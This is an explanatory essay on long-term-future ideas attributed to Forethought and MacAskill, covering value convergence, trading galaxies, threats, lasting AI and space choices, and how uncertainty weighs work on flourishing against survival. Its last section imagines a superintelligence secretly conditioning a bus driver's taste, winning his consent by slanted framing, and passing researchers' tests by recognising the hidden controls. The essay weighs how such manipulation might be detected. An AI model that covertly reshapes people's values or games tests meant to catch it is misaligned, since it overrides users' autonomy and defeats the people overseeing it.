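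People may not want to follow their wiser selves. After years of ethical reflection, you might conclude that your partner's interests deserve no special weight, but few people would cancel a partner's birthday present now because their wiser selves would think that.

Greater wealth could make people more generous, since there is only so much they can usefully spend on themselves. But so far the very rich have kept most of their money. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, that would earn them $800 billion a year. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of those earnings.

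### Trading with people who want something else

Forethought puts more hope in trade. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a wonderful society in the Milky Way, and a small minority wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy lives. The majority could keep our galaxy and let the minority have the rest in exchange for something the majority wants more. Both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for.

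Trade helps much less when both groups want as many galaxies as possible. Suppose one group wants to fill them with bliss and the other with wisdom. Suppose also that filling a galaxy with beings who are both blissful and wise gives each group 90 percent of what it wants from that galaxy. If each group controls half the galaxies, both can go from 50 percent of their ideal to 90. But if the second group controls only 1 percent, it can get at most 9 percent of its ideal, because the first group already has 99 percent of its own and would lose if such beings filled more than a tenth of all the galaxies. A minority with the right values could therefore miss out on most of the achievable value even if every possible bargain took place.

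Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can demand his resources by threatening to mistreat animals. Suppose people use 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit does 100 times as much harm as a unit used elsewhere does good. The total value is then 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than if nothing existed. Even threats that nobody carries out can transfer resources from people with good values to people willing to do terrible things. Forethought thinks it would be worth giving up a lot to prevent threats, but says it hasn't studied the problem in depth and isn't sure everyone would accept laws against them.

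Trade only works if people with the right values also have something to trade. MacAskill wants power spread widely because any single ruler probably has the wrong values and is less likely to correct them with nobody to argue with. Forethought thinks most people could do more good by assuming that minds can come to agree, and working on the future they would share, than by giving up on agreement and seeking power for themselves. In its example, a person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would raise the value of the future, by their own standards, by only about one part in a million of what they could achieve with total power.

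### Early choices that last

People might eventually agree on the best future and find that earlier decisions had ruled it out. MacAskill thinks companies are already making choices about AI that could have lasting effects. The character they give today's systems may influence how they train later ones, including a superintelligence, and only a handful of people decide what that character is. An AI could also copy its goals exactly into each new machine, whereas a human ruler's successors may change course.

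Choices about space could last for a different reason. Nobody could call back a ship travelling at almost the speed of light, and whoever reached a galaxy first might be hard to remove. Once the expansion of the universe had carried groups of galaxies out of contact with each other, no reformer could travel from one to another. MacAskill lists space governance and the rights of AI systems among the areas people could work on now.

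Superintelligence might also make contracts unbreakable. This would help people trade even if they don't trust each other, but it would also make unfair contracts permanent. Waiting to make a contract isn't always better, either. People whose needs are still modest might give up distant galaxies today for little in return, but once they were extremely rich, they might want every extra galaxy for themselves.

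How much anyone can do about this depends partly on whether the outcome is still open. Suppose you think a city council has an even chance of passing a bill. If its members are undecided, lobbying could easily help. If they will all follow the mayor, who has already chosen a side you don't know, it probably won't. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) applies this to the chance, p, that a surviving civilisation achieves a mostly-great future. It assumes that a given effort multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever they are. The gain from a small effort is then proportional to p × (1 − p), and for someone unsure of p, the expected gain is proportional to:

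average p × (1 − average p) − variance of p

If p is known to be 10 percent, the expected gain is 0.09. If there is instead a 90 percent chance that p is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 91 percent, the average is still 10 percent, but the expected gain falls to about 0.017, less than a fifth as much.

On Forethought's estimates, uncertainty reduces the expected gain from work on flourishing by about 60 percent. The chance of survival is less uncertain, so work on survival becomes about twice as good in comparison. With MacAskill's figures of 80 percent for survival and 10 percent for flourishing, the same effort would do 4.5 times as much good when spent on flourishing as on survival before this correction, and a little over twice as much after it. MacAskill's case for flourishing is therefore weaker but still holds, provided the same effort shifts both sets of odds equally.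 That assumption is very uncertain, because people know much more about preventing particular disasters than about improving a civilisation's values.

### Widening a taste or manufacturing one

CEV, the long reflection and viatopia all rely on what people would come to value, and a superintelligence could influence that. MacAskill wants AI to have some concern for other people and sometimes to nudge users in ways they would approve of on reflection. Wiblin replied that many people would find this creepy, especially if they disliked the values of whoever had programmed the AI.

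Suppose a bus driver named Tomas goes to a concert of smells, including wet ash, sweat and rotting meat. He leaves halfway through, feeling sick. Nine years later he goes every week and says no other art moves him as much. A superintelligence guided this change in his taste, and it could have used either of two methods.

It could have taught him by training his nose to tell hundreds of smells apart, starting him on easier pieces and explaining what the composers were trying to do. Or it could have secretly conditioned him by releasing traces of the worst smells whenever he was happy and steering him towards friends who loved the concerts. Either way, Tomas might end up describing his love of the art in the same words.

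| Test | Teaching | Secret conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas approves beforehand | Fails if he judges by the first concert | Passes if he agrees only to "art I'll come to love" |
| Tomas approves afterwards | Passes | Passes |
| He chooses between methods he understands | Passes if he picks it | Fails, unless the guide misleads him |
| He can go back | Passes | Passes if he no longer wants to |

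Requiring approval beforehand gives too much authority to the Tomas who felt sick, and would have kept him away from coffee and olives too. If he instead gives the guide general permission to improve his taste, he rules out little. Asking for his approval afterwards is useful mainly if he withholds it. Yudkowsky wants an AI to avoid changes that people would predictably regret, and if Tomas regretted his nine years, that would count heavily against them. But successful conditioning would also leave him without regret, so his approval is only weak evidence that the change was good.

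Letting Tomas make an informed choice between the two methods is a better test, because secret conditioning works only if he doesn't know about it. An informed choice also avoids part of Paul's problem about transformative experience, since he can understand how each method works without knowing what the concerts will be like for him later. A superintelligence could still win his consent by describing its preferred method more attractively. He might also knowingly choose conditioning. If his wife composed for smell, he might gladly take a drug that made him love her work. Nobody would have deceived him, and the drug might be good for their marriage, but his love of her work would not be evidence that it was good.

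Tomas might not want to go back even if he could, just as the victims in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* don't. He would learn more by spending a year away from the guide and his new friends. If he then went to a concert alone and felt nothing, his love of the music probably depended on them. If he still loved it, that wouldn't settle the matter, because learned associations can last, as when one bad oyster puts someone off oysters for life.

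Arbital suggests that a change in someone's moral beliefs is more likely to be progress if it comes from new facts, more arguments or better self-knowledge. Arguments rarely change people's taste, but learning to notice differences plays a similar role. If Tomas has been taught well, he should be able to tell two similar pieces apart without being told which is which. A guide could teach him this and also condition his taste, so it would also help to test whether the same method could make people love anything.

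Suppose researchers try each method on celebrated pieces and on random mixtures of smells. Teaching leads 70 percent of people to love the celebrated pieces and 5 percent to love the random ones. Conditioning leads 90 percent to love each kind, so we learn nothing about a piece from the fact that conditioned people love it. People who have been taught are 14 times as likely to love a celebrated piece as a random one, so their love is evidence about the piece, even though teaching wins fewer converts.

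A manipulative guide could also pass this test if it recognised the random mixtures and conditioned people to love only the others. The researchers would have to hide from it which mixtures were random, which would be hard if the guide were a superintelligence. Tomas could also learn from several guides with different makers, and stay in touch with an old friend who still can't stand the smell.
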